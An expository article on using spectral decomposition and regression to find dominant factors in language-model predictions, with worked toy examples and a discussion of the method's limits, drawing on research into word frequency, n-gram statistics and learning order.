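# Finding the dominant factors in a language model's behaviour by spectral decomposition, and the limits of the method

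## Behaviour as a table of numbers, and what a decomposition does to it

A language model's behaviour is how its predictions depend on the text it receives. Spectral decomposition is one way to summarise it. A researcher runs the model on many inputs, records its outputs in a table of numbers, and uses linear algebra to split the table into simple patterns, ranked from largest to smallest. Sometimes a few patterns account for most of the table. If a person can also describe what each of these tracks, such as how common a word is or whether a phrase has already appeared in the text, they are candidates for the dominant factors in the model's behaviour. A factor here means any influence on the predictions that a person can describe.

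Psychologists devised factor analysis in the early twentieth century to explain people's scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities. Around 1990, latent semantic analysis applied the idea to language by decomposing a table of words against documents, so that words with related meanings were close together in the leading patterns.

Linear algebra can split any table this way, even a table of random digits, so the existence of leading patterns is not a finding in itself. A researcher still needs evidence that a few patterns are enough to approximate the table, that they match something a person can name, and that the model relies on it.

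### From text to table

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it, by assigning a probability to every word that could follow. In practice the units are tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. To produce text, the system draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the preceding text and predicts again. Because everything the model writes is produced this way, a table of its next-token predictions can serve as a record of its behaviour.

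The network does not compute the probabilities directly. It first computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, the token's logit, and then applies a function called softmax, which exponentiates every logit and divides by the total:

P(token) = exp(logit of token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens.

The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If "he" has a logit 6 higher than "she", then "he" is e⁶, or about 400, times as probable. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) fixes it by mean-centring, which subtracts the average log probability over the whole vocabulary from each token's log probability. The centred logits of any one context then sum to zero.

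A behaviour matrix is a table that records what a model does, with inputs as rows and outputs or responses as columns. In the simplest version, each row is a context, each column is a token, and each entry is a centred logit. Other versions have columns for whole continuations, or for the change in a prediction when the input changes. The number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, and OLMo, one of the open models that Golowich and colleagues study, has a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens. The complete table is therefore too large to write down, and every published decomposition uses a sample of it.

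### Three decompositions and how they fit together

The singular value decomposition (SVD) applies to any matrix X, square or not, and writes it as a sum:

X = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

Each term is a component. The vector u holds one number per row and the vector v one number per column. Their product uvᵀ is a table whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢ times vⱼ, so all its rows are multiples of a single row. The u vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the v vectors. The singular values σ are positive numbers that measure the size of each component, in descending order. The entries of v are the component's loadings, which give how much each column contributes to it. The entries of σu are its scores, which give how strongly it is present in each row. The number of terms, r, is the rank of the full table.

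Eigendecomposition applies to square matrices. It finds the vectors v that a matrix C only stretches, so that Cv = λv. Each such vector is an eigenvector, and the stretching factor λ is its eigenvalue. If C is symmetric, eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are at right angles to one another. Every table X gives a symmetric matrix XᵀX. Its entry for two columns is the sum, over all rows, of the product of their values, so it measures how the columns vary together. Substituting the SVD into XᵀX gives XᵀXv = σ²v for every component, so the loadings of X are the eigenvectors of XᵀX, and the squared singular values are its eigenvalues.

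Principal component analysis (PCA) is the SVD of a table whose column means have been subtracted. For such a table, XᵀX divided by one less than the number of rows is the covariance matrix. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive PCA by looking for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from row to row, given that the squared weights must add up to 1. Calculus shows that the weights must form an eigenvector of the covariance matrix and that the variance of the sum is the corresponding eigenvalue, so the solution is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The next component solves the same problem with the added condition that it be uncorrelated with the one before. The sign of a component is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of all its scores and loadings together changes nothing.

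The main reason to trust the SVD as a summary is a theorem that Carl Eckart and Gale Young published in 1936. For any table and any number q smaller than its rank, the first q components of the SVD add up to the table of rank q with the smallest sum of squared differences from the original. (If two singular values tie at the cutoff, other tables may do equally well.) *Principal component analysis* (Greenacre, Groenen and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically, using Pythagoras' theorem. Each row is a point whose squared distance from the centre is fixed, and any plane through the centre splits that squared distance into a part within the plane and a part perpendicular to it. The plane that captures the most variation therefore also leaves the smallest error.

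The squared error left after the cut equals the sum of the squared singular values removed. The sum of those kept, divided by the sum of all the squared singular values, is the explained variance, the share of the table's total squared variation that the kept components reproduce. Analysts choose how much is enough by habit. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% as a common cut-off and call it subjective.

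### Four contexts and three tokens

The following example, with invented numbers, illustrates these points in a table small enough to check by hand. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, "he", "she" and the full stop, and a researcher records its centred logits in four contexts.

| Context | "he" | "she" | "." |
|---|---|---|---|
| The king said that | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| The king had eaten before | 2 | −4 | 2 |
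| The queen said that | −2 | 4 | −2 |
| The queen had eaten before | −4 | 2 | 2 |

After "The king said that", softmax gives "he" a probability of 99.5%. After "The king had eaten before", the sentence could end or go on, and "he" and the full stop get just under 50% each. The probabilities for the two contexts about the queen are the same, with "she" in place of "he".

Every column already sums to zero, so SVD and PCA give the same components. The matrix XᵀX has the rows (40, −32, −8), (−32, 40, −8) and (−8, −8, 16). Multiplying it by the vector (1, −1, 0) gives (72, −72, 0), which is 72 times the original vector. Multiplying it by (1, 1, −2) gives (24, 24, −48), which is 24 times the original. The remaining orthogonal direction, (1, 1, 1), goes to zero. The nonzero singular values are therefore √72 and √24, and the table has rank 2.

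The larger component contrasts "he" with "she" and ignores the full stop. Scaled to length 1, its loadings are (1, −1, 0)/√2, and its scores are about 4.24 in both contexts about the king and −4.24 in both about the queen. The smaller component contrasts the two pronouns with the full stop. Its loadings are (1, 1, −2)/√6, and its scores are about 2.45 after "said that" and −2.45 after "had eaten before". Multiplying scores by loadings splits every row into two parts that add up exactly:

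| Context | Logits | "He" against "she" | Pronouns against full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The king said that | (4, −2, −2) | (3, −3, 0) | (1, 1, −2) |
| The king had eaten before | (2, −4, 2) | (3, −3, 0) | (−1, −1, 2) |
| The queen said that | (−2, 4, −2) | (−3, 3, 0) | (1, 1, −2) |
| The queen had eaten before | (−4, 2, 2) | (−3, 3, 0) | (−1, −1, 2) |

The squares of all twelve logits add up to 96. The "he"/"she" component accounts for 72 (75%) and the full-stop component for the other 24 (25%). By the theorem, no rank-1 table is closer to the original than the "he"/"she" component.

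Whether 75% is close depends on what one wants to know, because the best approximation to the logits in squared error can still be a poor account of what the model would write. Without the full-stop component, the logits for "The king had eaten before" become (3, −3, 0). Softmax turns these into a 95% probability for "he" and under 5% for the full stop, although the original logits made the two equally likely.

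### What a low-rank table does and does not establish

We could make three claims about the invented table, and each needs different evidence. The first is that the table has two components, the second is that the obvious names for them are correct, and the third is that the model keeps track of the subject's gender and of whether the clause can end.

One claim is that the table has low approximate rank, meaning that a few components rebuild it within a stated error. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, define this precisely for tables whose columns are possible continuations of the text. Leaving some technical conditions aside, a model has ε-approximate logit rank d if some table of rank d differs from the true centred logits by no more than ε on average, where contexts and continuations are weighted roughly as in the model's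 own distribution. A low rank is informative only if it is well below the limit already set by the table's shape and the network's design. The toy table's rank of 2 is uninformative, because any table with three columns whose rows sum to zero has rank at most 2. Golowich and colleagues note that essentially all modern language models compute the logit of a single next token from an internal vector of fixed length, and the length of that vector caps the rank of any plain table of contexts against tokens.

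A further claim is that the leading components can be named. Jolliffe and Cadima give an example where this works, using nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The largest component explains 78.8% of the variance, and all its loadings have the same sign, so they call it overall size. The next explains 16.7% and contrasts the three length measurements with the six that concern height and width, so they read it as an aspect of shape. When they plot the teeth on these two components, one compact cluster appears to be a single species and a looser group some related, unidentified animal, which gives their reading some outside support. Nine columns are easy to read, but they warn that with many columns the first few components often draw on a large number of them and become hard to interpret, and a table with tens of thousands of tokens is an extreme case.

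A good fit also doesn't show which names for the patterns are right. Two other patterns reproduce the toy table exactly: "he" against the rest, (4, −2, −2), and "she" against the rest, (−2, 4, −2). The four rows are then the "he" pattern, the "she" pattern reversed, the "she" pattern, and the "he" pattern reversed. Neither pattern corresponds to gender or to punctuation. The SVD gives a different pair because the method requires the components to be at right angles and the leading component to capture as much variance as possible. There is no general reason to expect the influences on a model's predictions to meet these requirements. Statisticians have long rotated the leading components into combinations that are easier to read, which keeps the total explained variance but spreads it more evenly. A drawback, as Jolliffe and Cadima note, is that rotated components can look quite different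 when the analyst keeps one more of them.

The hardest claim to support is that the model uses the property a component is named after. A behaviour matrix contains only outputs, and very different computations can produce the same outputs. A model with a general representation of the subject's gender would produce the toy table, but so would a model that had separately memorised that "he" tends to follow "king" and "she" tends to follow "queen". Jurafsky and Martin remark that a model that repeatedly met sentences like "The professor said that he" might come to associate professors only with male pronouns. Such a model would give "The professor said that" a high score on the "he"/"she" component even though the sentence does not reveal the professor's gender. "Gender of the subject" would then be the wrong name for the component, and "the pronoun that usually follows this noun in the training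 text" would be a better one, but the four original contexts are consistent with both.

To support a claim about use, a researcher has to change either the input, as with the professor, or a model part (a piece of the network, such as a layer), and predict the result. Decomposing the network's weights (the numbers set by training) does not replace this step, even though the SVD works on weights as well as it does on data. In *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, an informal explainer on the SVD of a network's internal activity, Feucht (2026) cautions that using the same method on both does not connect the two analyses. A leading component of a weight matrix is a direction that the matrix can amplify strongly, but ordinary text may never send a signal in that direction.

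### Choices that change the components

All three claims concern a particular table, which the researcher made. The choice of inputs matters most, as the toy example shows. Suppose the sample holds eight contexts: three like "The king said that", three like "The queen had eaten before", and one of each other kind. The model and its logits for each context are unchanged, but male subjects now tend to occur where a pronoun must follow, and female subjects where the sentence may end. The leading component's share of the variance rises to 83%, and its loadings become 0.81 for "he", −0.52 for "she" and −0.29 for the full stop. It now mixes the two influences that the balanced sample had separated. The remaining component mostly sets "she" against the full stop. Natural text contains many such correlations, so components computed from it may reflect how factors occur together as well as the factors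 themselves.

Centring determines what counts as variation. Suppose the researcher samples only the two contexts about the king. PCA subtracts the column means, (3, −3, 0), which removes the whole preference for "he" over "she", so the full-stop contrast explains 100% of the remaining variation. In an SVD of the same two rows without column-centring, the "he"/"she" contrast again accounts for 75% of the total. Both results are correct, because PCA describes how the model's predictions differ between inputs, while the uncentred SVD also includes what they have in common. Jolliffe and Cadima report that the two versions often have many similar components, more than one might expect, but this example shows that the components need not be similar.

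Subtracting the mean of each row, as the definition of centred logits requires, has a different effect because it makes the PCA compare tokens with each other. Greenacre and colleagues describe logratio analysis, a method from geochemistry for data in which only relative amounts matter. It takes logarithms, centres each row and then runs a PCA, which is exactly what a PCA of centred logits does to a model's probabilities. They point out that this is equivalent to a PCA of the logarithms of all pairwise ratios between columns. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a component is therefore a pattern in about five billion comparisons of how much more likely one token is than another. A table of raw probabilities would be different, and might have a different rank, because softmax is not linear.

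Scale also affects the result, because the method ranks factors by variance, and variance depends on units. Greenacre and colleagues show this with five indicators from a survey of happiness in 149 countries. Life expectancy, in years, has a far wider numerical range than the others and would have dominated the analysis, so they divide each indicator by its standard deviation. Logits share a unit, so standardising them is optional, but it still changes the result. In the balanced toy table, it moves the split from 75% and 25% to 60% and 40%, because the full stop's logits vary less than the pronouns' and standardising gives them equal variance.

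The analyst also has to choose what to do with the leftover components, and the statistical habit of treating them as noise can mislead. In the happiness survey, two components explain 71.5% of the variance, and Greenacre and colleagues treat the remaining 28.5% as random or unexplained, which is reasonable because some of the variation in a survey is measurement error. A language model's logits contain almost no measurement error, because the same context gives the same logits apart from small numerical differences between machines, so whatever the leading components leave out is still behaviour. It may be rare behaviour, since frequent behaviour contributes more to the variance. If one context in a thousand draws a response unlike all the others, with logits of ordinary size, that response makes up about 0.1% of the total variation, and a summary that explains 99% of the table can miss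 it completely.

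## Three named predictors of word probabilities

A researcher who extracts components first and names them afterwards may choose the wrong names. Researchers can instead choose the factors in advance, express each as a number, and measure how well those numbers predict the model's output. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) does this with three factors: how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence. Together these explain up to 98% of the variance in the log probabilities that language models give to words. The share is highest early in training, when the models have learned little except which words are common. It later falls steeply but stays at or above half.

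### The words, the predictors and the regression

The study covers 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in its training. Most belong to Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia models are Transformers, like most current language models, so they can use every earlier token directly when predicting the next one. Michaelov and colleagues also trained small models with two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, to find out whether the design matters. These models carry forward a running summary of the text instead.

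They took sentences from a large collection of web text, picked one word in each, and recorded the log probability that every checkpoint assigned to that word given the words before it. This produced a behaviour matrix with one row per word in context and one column per checkpoint. They fitted their regressions to 77,999 words and checked them on another 39,474.

Frequency is the simplest predictor. It is the logarithm of a word's share of a training corpus, meaning the number of times the word occurs divided by the size of the corpus.

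The n-gram predictor also relies on counting. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and a 5-gram estimate gives the probability of a word given the four words before it. Suppose "cat sat on the" occurs 1,000 times in the corpus and "cat sat on the mat" occurs 200 times. The estimate for "mat" is then 0.2. If "cat sat on the mat" never occurs, the method drops "cat", divides the count of "sat on the mat" by the count of "sat on the", and multiplies the result by 0.4 as a penalty. It keeps dropping words until it finds a match, and if nothing matches, it uses the word's frequency. The estimates do not add up to 1 over the vocabulary, so they are not strictly probabilities.

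To measure similarity in meaning, Michaelov and colleagues used fastText, which represents each word as a vector, with similar vectors for words that occur in similar contexts. They averaged the vectors of all the preceding words and took the cosine between this average and the vector of the word itself. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. They computed the average both with equal weights and with more weight on later words, which made little difference.

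The regression then looks for the constants that best fit the equation

log P(word) ≈ a + b₁ × frequency + b₂ × 5-gram estimate + b₃ × similarity,

where frequency and the 5-gram estimate are both logarithms. Each checkpoint gets its own regression. Michaelov and colleagues standardised all the variables, so a coefficient of 0.5 means that the log probability rises by half a standard deviation when that predictor rises by one and the others stay the same. R² is the explained variance for that checkpoint's column.

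### Where the 98% comes from

Early in training, the frequency coefficient rises steeply from about zero. The similarity coefficient rises with it, while the 5-gram coefficient stays flat or dips slightly below zero. R² peaks at the same time as the frequency coefficient, at between 0.86 and 0.98 depending on the model. If a model used only word frequency, it would give a word the same probability in every context, and frequency alone would explain all of the variance. An R² of 0.98 therefore means that the checkpoint's probabilities depend almost entirely on word frequency.

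In Pythia, the correlations between the models' log probabilities and the n-gram estimates peak in order of n-gram length, starting with word frequency. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) puts the peaks for two- and three-word sequences at around step 1,000 of 143,000, so the best fit must come within the first 1% of training.

After the peak, the frequency coefficient falls and the 5-gram coefficient rises sharply, until both level off. R² falls along with the frequency coefficient, then stabilises in models with fewer than about half a billion parameters. It falls furthest in the largest models. R² is below 0.5 only at checkpoints from the first 32 steps of training, or the first 64 or 128 in the two smallest models.

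The R² of these regressions is almost the same on the 39,474 words they had not used, and it barely changes when the n-gram counts come from a corpus other than the model's own training text. From step 80 onwards, the log probabilities of the small Transformer, Mamba and RWKV models correlate with one another at 0.93 or higher at every step that Michaelov and colleagues compared. However, they trained these models for only 4,000 steps, on about two billion tokens, and none had more than 169 million parameters. Results for large models late in training are available only for Transformers.

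### How correlated predictors share credit

As models learn, the coefficients shift from frequency towards longer sequences. The shift alone doesn't establish that models replace one with the other, because common words also tend to have high 5-gram estimates, which makes the size of the coefficients depend on how one writes the equation.

Opedal, Chodroff and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Context in Reading Time Prediction*, worked out the problem for regressions that predict how long people look at a word. These usually include the word's log frequency and its surprisal, which is minus the log of the probability that a language model gives it. One can replace surprisal with the strength of the association between word and context, which is log probability minus log frequency. This is a linear combination of the two old predictors, so the regression makes the same predictions and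 has the same R², but the coefficient of frequency changes.

The same substitution works here. In place of the 5-gram estimate, take the 5-gram estimate minus frequency, which measures how much the preceding words raise the probability of the next one. The equation becomes

log P(word) ≈ a + (b₁ + b₂) × frequency + b₂ × (5-gram estimate − frequency) + b₃ × similarity.

Suppose that, before standardising, b₁ falls from 0.9 to 0.3 over training while b₂ rises from 0 to 0.6. In the original form, frequency loses two thirds of its influence, but in the new form its coefficient stays at 0.9 and the model only adds information from context. Michaelov and colleagues report that when one coefficient falls, the other usually rises, so the new form may describe their results about as well as the original.

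Dividing R² among predictors has the same difficulty. Opedal and colleagues used a method that adds the predictors in every order and averages how much each one improves the fit. In eye-tracking data from eleven languages, context received a much smaller share of R² after they removed from surprisal everything that frequency could predict, although total R² stayed the same. The overlap belongs to both predictors, and the analyst decides whether to assign it to one of them.

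The regression is more informative about similarity. Similarities from one set of fastText vectors correlate with frequency at 0.67 to 0.69, perhaps because rare words get poorer vectors, while those from another set correlate at only 0.34 to 0.35. The two sets also correlate quite differently with the models' log probabilities, but most of that difference disappears once the regression includes frequency and the 5-gram estimate. Similarity still has a positive coefficient, so similarity in meaning accounts for something that the other two predictors do not. This conclusion is easier to defend than any exact estimate of how much each predictor contributes.

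Michaelov and colleagues also take the positive coefficient that frequency keeps late in training as a sign that models over-predict common words. This is less certain, because even a model that gave every word its true probability might show a positive coefficient. Counts give a poor estimate when the corpus contains few copies of a sequence, and frequency helps to correct it. The regression alone also cannot show that a model computes anything like an n-gram count. N-gram estimates are decent predictions, so any model that predicts English well will match them to some extent, however it works. As evidence that models do compute something like these counts, Michaelov and colleagues cite studies of the networks' internals, including one that found parts of Pythia that predict a word from the single word before it.

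### What the regression leaves out

The regression uses only one number from each prediction. In the invented example of the previous section, the model gives "he" and the full stop just under 50% each after "The king had eaten before". If the next word is "he", the study would record only the log of its probability, so it could not distinguish this model from one that gave the full stop's share to "she".

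Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, compared whole distributions instead. Each of his rules uses up to seven preceding tokens, and keeps each token, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard. For example, one rule might use the counts for "the", any token, then "dog". For each context he picked the rule whose distribution was closest to the model's. On short children's stories, the chosen rule and a 160-million-parameter model agreed on the most likely next token 78% of the time, and on Wikipedia the best figure was 68%. But he chose each rule from several hundred candidates after seeing the model's prediction. A single fixed rule, which always uses the longest match available, agreed only 57% of the time on the stories. Nguyen calls his rules descriptions because they do not explain why a particular rule fits a particular context. The regression of Michaelov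 and colleagues is a stricter test because it uses one set of coefficients for every word.

R² also depends on which words are in the sample. Running text mixes very common words with rare ones, so frequency can explain more of the variation. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, studied only the words that people typed to complete 3,085 unfinished sentences, most of which are plausible where they occur. Across these words, Pythia's probabilities had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with frequency and 0.48 with 5-gram estimates from Wikipedia. The 5-gram correlation also weakened with size, from 0.57 at 70 million parameters to 0.44 at 2.8 billion, while larger models generally matched people's answers better. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the 160-million-parameter model's five likeliest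 continuations include "new", which often follows "a" but has nothing to do with bees. The 2.8-billion-parameter model's top five include "colony" and a fragment that may be the start of "wasp". These correlations are not directly comparable with the regression's R², since the corpus and the measure differ, but they suggest that frequency helps little in choosing between plausible words.

An R² of 0.5 can still mean large errors in the predicted probabilities. If the natural logarithms of the probabilities have a standard deviation of 3, the regression's typical error is about 2.1, or a factor of about eight in the probability. With an R² of 0.98, the typical error would be a factor of about 1.5.

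Some evidence suggests that this remainder may include predictions that need reasoning or distant context. The largest Pythia models depart furthest from the three predictors in the same late phase of training in which they begin to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found a similar order of events in Pythia models with one billion parameters or more. The models' agreement with n-gram statistics peaked before their accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rose sharply. Both findings are correlations, and much else changes during training too.

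The sentences in the regression study were poorly suited to finding such predictions. Each context is part of a single sentence, so no prediction can depend on an earlier paragraph. Michaelov and colleagues also left out every sentence with a capitalised word after the first, which removes most names and, with them, many of the facts that a model might have to recall. The three predictors might explain less on long documents.

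### Names first or components first

Researchers can reuse predictors that they name in advance. The coefficient of frequency means the same thing at step 500 and at step 143,000, whereas separate decompositions of the two checkpoints might give components with no obvious counterparts. The predictors can also be applied to other problems, as Michaelov and Levy did with human reading. People read predictable words faster, yet beyond a certain point better language models predict reading times worse. Michaelov and Levy proposed that readers respond mainly to short-range statistics, which strong models have moved beyond. Nobody could have made this proposal from an unnamed component. In eye-tracking records of 470 people, reading times correlated best with frequency and two-word sequences, and Pythia's fit to them was usually best at the checkpoints that most resembled n-gram models. This supports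 the proposal but does not prove it.

However, a regression can only measure the factors that someone thought to include. If a fourth factor accounted for much of the remaining variance, R² would not identify it, or even show whether the remainder was one pattern or thousands.

An SVD of the same table would help with this. If every checkpoint's regression uses the same three predictors, the fitted values form a table of rank 3 at most after each column's mean is subtracted. By the Eckart-Young theorem, the three predictors therefore cannot explain more of the table's total variance than its three leading components do. If they came close to that limit, they would span nearly the same patterns as the leading components. If they fell well short, some large shared pattern would remain unnamed, and one could look for it by decomposing the regression's residuals. Michaelov and colleagues do not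 make this comparison.

Li and colleagues started from components, though they decomposed the models' internal vectors rather than their outputs. They computed the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the final layer's vectors for 15,000 pieces of text, and used them to measure how evenly the variance spreads over directions. The spread narrowed at the start of training, then widened, then usually narrowed again. They could identify these stages from the eigenvalues without a list of factors, but they needed a named predictor to find out what the models were learning in each. They used n-gram statistics, and found that the models' agreement with them peaked towards the end of the widening.

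They also tested how much a model's abilities depend on the leading directions. When they kept only the top ten, the one-billion-parameter Pythia model's accuracy on SciQ, a science test with four answer choices per question, fell from 83.8% to 22.5%, which is about chance. Removing the top directions instead had little effect.

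## Components of the text statistics that a model is trained on

The regressions in the previous section describe how a model learns word frequency first and longer sequences later, but they do not explain why. One possible explanation is that the training text has dominant components of its own. A researcher can count how often each token follows each context in a corpus, put the proportions in a table and decompose the table without running a model. Training pushes a model's predictions towards these proportions, so the largest components of the text might also become the largest components of the behaviour matrix, and the model might learn them from largest to smallest. Both claims have been proved for very simple networks, but the evidence for transformers is mostly indirect.

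### Word vectors as a factorised table

The idea became prominent with word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. It learns two vectors for every word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words. For each real pair of neighbouring words in the corpus, the program also pairs the same word with k randomly drawn neighbours. It then adjusts the vectors so that their dot product is high for the real pair and low for the random pairs.

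In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved that this procedure implicitly factorises a table. As *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) restates their result, the best possible vectors w and c satisfy

w · c = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))] − log k.

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, the natural logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance predicts. Two words that occur together eight times as often as chance predicts have a PMI of 2.08. With five random pairs for every real one, the dot product of their vectors should be 0.47.

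The equation holds exactly only if the vectors are long enough to reproduce the whole table. Shorter vectors force a low-rank approximation. According to *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), lengthening them adds progressively finer components. The approximation differs from a plain SVD of the PMI table because word2vec gives more weight to pairs that occur often, as *Matrix Factorization using Window Sampling and Negative Sampling for Improved Word Representations* (2016) explains. A plain SVD may not exist, because two words that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity. *Word Embeddings as Statistical Estimators* (2023) discusses this problem.

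*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (2025) avoids both problems by replacing word2vec's objective with a close approximation. The approximation is a matrix factorisation with squared error, and in its exact solution the vectors acquire components of the corpus statistics one at a time. On Wikipedia, the approximate and original versions developed very similarly during training and did about equally well on standard benchmarks. This is good evidence that the result holds for word vectors trained on real text. It does not cover predictions that depend on a whole context, because word2vec gives a word the same vector in every sentence.

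### Why large components come first

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derives the order in which a network learns to predict an item's properties, such as whether a canary or an oak can move. The network multiplies the input by one weight matrix and the result by another, with no nonlinear step in between. Training reduces the squared error in small steps. The relevant table contains the correlations between inputs and outputs. Its SVD has one component that separates animals from plants and smaller ones that separate birds from fish and trees from flowers.

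If the weights start small and the inputs are uncorrelated with one another, the network learns each component independently. A component of size s that starts at a small value ε comes within ε of its final size after a time of about

t = (τ / s) ln(s / ε),

where τ depends on the learning rate. With ε = 0.001, a component of size 3 takes 2.7τ and one of size 1 takes 6.9τ. Learning is slow at first because each matrix changes at a rate proportional to the other, and both are nearly zero. Once a component has begun to grow, it speeds up its own growth, and a larger s makes this happen sooner.

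This result requires more than one layer of weights. Saxe and colleagues also solved the case of a single weight matrix, which can represent exactly the same functions. With a single matrix, every component approaches its final value at the same relative rate, and the component of size 3 takes 8.0τ to come within 0.001 of its final value, slightly longer than the smaller one. The order of learning therefore depends on the network as well as the text statistics.

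Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, brought the argument closer to language models. They built a table with a 1 wherever a word follows a context at least once in the training data and a 0 elsewhere, then subtracted each context's average over the vocabulary. They proved that a model learns the larger components of this table first when the training objective is squared error and training can adjust each context's vector freely. Language models instead use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, and must compute a context's vector from its words. Zhao and Thrampoulidis observed the same order in simulations with cross-entropy but did not prove it.

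They also trained a two-layer transformer on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". After 20 passes through the data, the model separated animals from plants, and between passes 40 and 200 it learned finer categories, such as organisms that live in water. Although this experiment used a transformer, the model was tiny and its training data had an obvious hierarchy.

In less artificial text, sampled from children's stories and Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, they found that single components had no clear interpretation. Recognisable groups appeared only when they sorted words by their signs on the leading five to seven components together. For example, past-tense verbs shared one pattern of pluses and minuses, and months shared another.

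### Modes and the weight of each context

A table of zeros and ones treats a continuation that occurs once the same as one that occurs a million times. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) use probabilities and account for how often each context occurs. Let q(x) be the probability of a context x, and q(y|x) the probability that y follows it. Both x and y can be sequences of several tokens. Chen and Murfet treat the probabilities q(y|x) as a linear map from each context to its distribution over continuations.

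An SVD of a linear map depends on the inner products used to measure lengths and angles. For continuations, Chen and Murfet use the ordinary dot product. For contexts, they divide each term of the dot product by q(x), the probability of context x, so a context with probability 0.01 has a squared length of 100. They show that this is equivalent to multiplying every entry for context x by √q(x) and then taking an ordinary SVD. Because errors are squared, an error in a context's predictions counts in proportion to how often the context occurs.

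The components of this weighted table are its modes. Each mode has a singular value s, a pattern u over continuations and a pattern v over contexts, and together the modes rebuild the probabilities exactly:

q(y|x) = s₁v₁(x)u₁(y) + s₂v₂(x)u₂(y) + …

Word frequency is important early partly because the decomposition does not subtract an average first. If context made no difference, every context would have the same distribution over next tokens, equal to the overall word frequencies, and the table would have a single mode with those frequencies as its pattern. Real contexts have different distributions, but what these have in common still contributes to the leading modes.

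The following invented example shows why the weighting matters. It has three contexts, each with one possible continuation, and two corpora that differ only in how often the contexts occur.

| Context | Probability of "to" | Probability of "Kong" | Share of corpus A | Share of corpus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| according | 1 | 0 | 20% | 40% |
| belongs | 1 | 0 | 20% | 40% |
| Hong | 0 | 1 | 60% | 20% |

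An unweighted SVD gives the same result for both corpora. The "to" component covers two contexts and the "Kong" component covers one, so their squared singular values are 2 and 1. "To" therefore leads with 67% of the total. With Chen and Murfet's weighting, each squared singular value is the combined probability of the contexts involved, so "Kong" leads in corpus A with 0.6 against 0.4, and "to" leads in corpus B with 0.8 against 0.2. The rule for predicting the next word is the same in both corpora, so a change in the leading mode does not necessarily mean that the language has changed.

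The same calculation works whenever a group of contexts always leads to one continuation and no other context does. For a single such context x, the singular value is √q(x). Chen and Murfet's lemma for groups of contexts multiplies the singular value by the square root of the number of contexts, but that factor is inconsistent with their inner product.

Chen and Murfet's weighting also fits the theory of learning order. Suppose a researcher gives the linear network of Saxe and colleagues each context as a separate input and rescales the inputs so that rare and common contexts have the same average squared size. The correlation between inputs and outputs is then exactly Chen and Murfet's weighted table, so the network learns the modes in order of singular value. A fixed phrase whose first word is 100 times rarer takes about ten times as long to learn, apart from the logarithmic factor. Without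 the rescaling, it takes about 100 times as long. So even in a linear network, the delay depends on how the text is encoded as well as on how often the phrase occurs.

### Modes of real text

Chen and Murfet computed leading components for samples of up to 25,000 documents from the Pile, a large text collection used to train the Pythia models. For pairs of single tokens, the largest component mostly predicts a comma, and to a lesser extent a full stop. Its strongest contexts include "Additionally", "Similarly" and the number 370. For two-token contexts, the seventh component predicts "to" after "in response", "in order" and "were subjected", and the sixteenth predicts a closing bracket after an opening bracket and a Roman numeral.

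These calculations leave out the frequency weighting, which changes what the sizes of the singular values mean. In an unweighted table, n contexts that always lead to the same continuation give a singular value of √n. The "to" component's singular value of 46.18 therefore corresponds to about 2,100 different contexts, whether each occurs ten times or ten thousand times. The components are ranked by something closer to the variety of contexts than to their frequency, and the weighted modes of the same text could come in a different order.

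The components are easy to label by what comes next, but such a label does not by itself identify a factor that influences the prediction, such as an opened bracket. In the sample, a comma follows both "Additionally" and 370, probably for different reasons, and they seem to have nothing else in common. A model could predict both commas through separate computations, and the decomposition would still group the two together.

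### What is lost when small modes are dropped

Keeping only the largest modes gives the closest table of that rank, measured by frequency-weighted squared error. Rare behaviour contributes little to this error, so it is easily lost, as with the logit tables of the first section. Here, that probably includes many rare names and fixed expressions.

Combinations of properties may also be among the first information lost when lower-ranked components are dropped. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) analyses a mathematical model of co-occurrence in which each word has independent attributes, each with its own strength. The eigenvalue for a pair of attributes is proportional to the product of their strengths. If the strengths are well below 1, the leading components represent single attributes, and interactions between attributes rank lower.

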